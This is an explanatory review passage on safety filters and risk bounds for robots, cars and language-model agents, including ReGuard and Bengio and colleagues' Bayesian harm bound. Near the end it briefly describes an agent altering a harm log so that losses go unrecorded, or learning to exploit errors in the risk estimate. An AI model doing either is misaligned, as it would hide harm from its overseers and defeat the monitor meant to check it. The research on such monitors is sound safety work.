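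*DreamGuard* (2026) tries to reduce computation by using a small neural network to keep a compact running estimate of the risk, instead of running a language model to predict ahead at every step.

### Safety filters in a learned state space

A car that drives at 20 m/s towards a wall 10 m away hasn't crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A safety filter is meant to override the planner just before the system enters such a state, and to leave the planner's commands unchanged until then.

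To find these states, engineers define a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is already a failure. The safety value V(s) is the lowest margin that will occur from then on if the system does its best to stay safe:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)},

where the maximum is over the next states s′ that the available actions lead to. If ℓ is 3 now but every action leads to a state with a value of −1 or lower, V is also −1 or lower. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but failure is certain.

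Calculating V normally requires equations of motion and a formula for the margin, but nobody has a practical formula for sweets falling out of an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both with models learned from data. A world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A second network learns from labelled images which latent states are failures. The filter then learns V from simulations in the world model, so this step causes no more real spills.

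The researchers first tested this on a simulated car, for which they could calculate the correct answer. The filter wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. It avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states in which one was avoidable, compared with 246 for a filter that knew the car's exact position. During training, the researchers limited each imagined run to 25 steps, or 1.25 s of driving, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data.

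In another experiment, a real robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles. It spilled some in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of only one sweet. The filter worked equally well with Skittles bags of other colours, but failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the network recognised the M&M's bags as similar but had never learned how they move.

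The filter can prevent only outcomes that its world model can predict, so the training data must include failures. For the robot, 150 of the 1,300 training runs were demonstrations with spills. A company could produce failed deletions in a copy of its database, but failures outside the copy would still be missing from the training data. Nakamura and colleagues state that their working system has no formal guarantee, because errors can arise in the world model, the failure classifier and the calculation of V.

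*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) extends the approach to language-model agents. Its filter, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation and learns from the eventual outcome of its actions. When it classifies an action as unsafe, it supplies a safer one instead of just refusing.

In simulated driving, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a filter with access to the exact state. GPT-5, on its lowest thinking setting and without special training, did so in 39.5%. But ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover from mistakes. It correctly identified 99% of the actions after which it could keep the car safe, but only 56% of those after which it couldn't.

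The second test was a shopping task in which the agent had to remove items from a cart to stay within a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, but eight cases are too few to rank the two. The task also resembles a physical problem more than most office work does, because the state is a short list of prices and the margin is the budget minus the total, whereas deleting the right customers has no such obvious margin. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that training requires a simulator with reliable signals of harm, which many kinds of agent work lack.

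### A bound based on the most pessimistic plausible theory

Several explanations may fit the same data, and they may disagree about how dangerous an action is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The majority may be wrong. If the committee instead uses the highest harm estimate of any member, it can't underestimate the true risk. It would then have to listen to its least sensible members too, so the method considers only theories that remain plausible:

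1. Give each theory a prior probability, and update it as data come in.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
3. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it.
4. Use the highest harm probability among the theories kept.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this figure, however long the agent runs.

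Suppose an evaluator has three theories about a deletion query and initially considers them equally likely:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The query matches only former customers | 90% | 0.01% |
| It sometimes matches returning customers | 9% | 2% |
| It matches customers who have paused their contracts | 1% | 50% |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of 0.7%. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, δ is 5% and α has to be below 1.67%. With α at 1.6%, the method drops the third theory and the bound is 2%. For 99% probability, α has to be below 0.33%, so the method keeps the third theory and the bound rises to 50%.

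The bound doesn't require independent observations, which is useful because an agent's choices affect the data it receives. But the true theory must be on the evaluator's list with a prior probability above zero. The list can be infinite as long as the theories can be numbered. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below 5 in 100 million for the bound to hold with 95% probability, so the evaluator would keep theories that were almost certainly false given the data. It would also have to calculate all these probabilities, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem.

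The method was tested in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten slot machines, and the game ended in an explosion if the payout was too high. When α was very small, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent.

The bound also depends on how the system logs harm. One theory might predict when records are lost, and another might predict when the log shows a loss. As long as the log works, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data can't separate them. An agent that could alter the log might cause a loss that never appears in it. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting such tampering as harm in its own right. Another open problem they list is how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

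### Vehicles also need more than physics

Equations of motion don't cover everything that can go wrong with a vehicle either. In the ship example, ten of the 17 risk factors had no such equation. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, examined faults that needn't involve a collision at all. Their simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal with limited fuel. They then introduced faulty commands, for example to skip a checkpoint, and ran each safety layer 108 times:

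| Safety layer | Detection rate for mission faults | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Switches to a simpler controller when driving becomes unsafe (Simplex) | 0% | 44% |
| Chooses movements that avoid other vehicles (ORCA) | 0% | 40% |
| Predicts driving safety | 0% | 48% |
| Checks the mission rules for the present moment | 41% | 44% |
| Predicts driving safety and mission progress | 59% | 73% |

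The zeros for the collision-based layers result more from the design of the test than from any weakness in the layers, which don't use information about checkpoints, zones or fuel. Still, a car can keep a safe distance from everyone while carrying out a useless or forbidden plan.

At each step, the best monitor uses a motion model to predict where the car will be, then updates the remaining fuel and the list of checkpoints passed. The second calculation is bookkeeping, like tracking which records the earlier steps of a software agent's plan have changed. Looking ahead mattered for both calculations. The car completed 52% of its missions with a horizon of one step and 72% with a horizon of four. Extending the horizon to eight steps hardly helped.

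In a small test without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on the horizon. Of the 30 missions that failed despite the monitor, nine involved late or missing detection. The fallback had activated in all 30, but it could only slow the car down and keep it in its lane. The car would have needed a new plan to return to a missed checkpoint.
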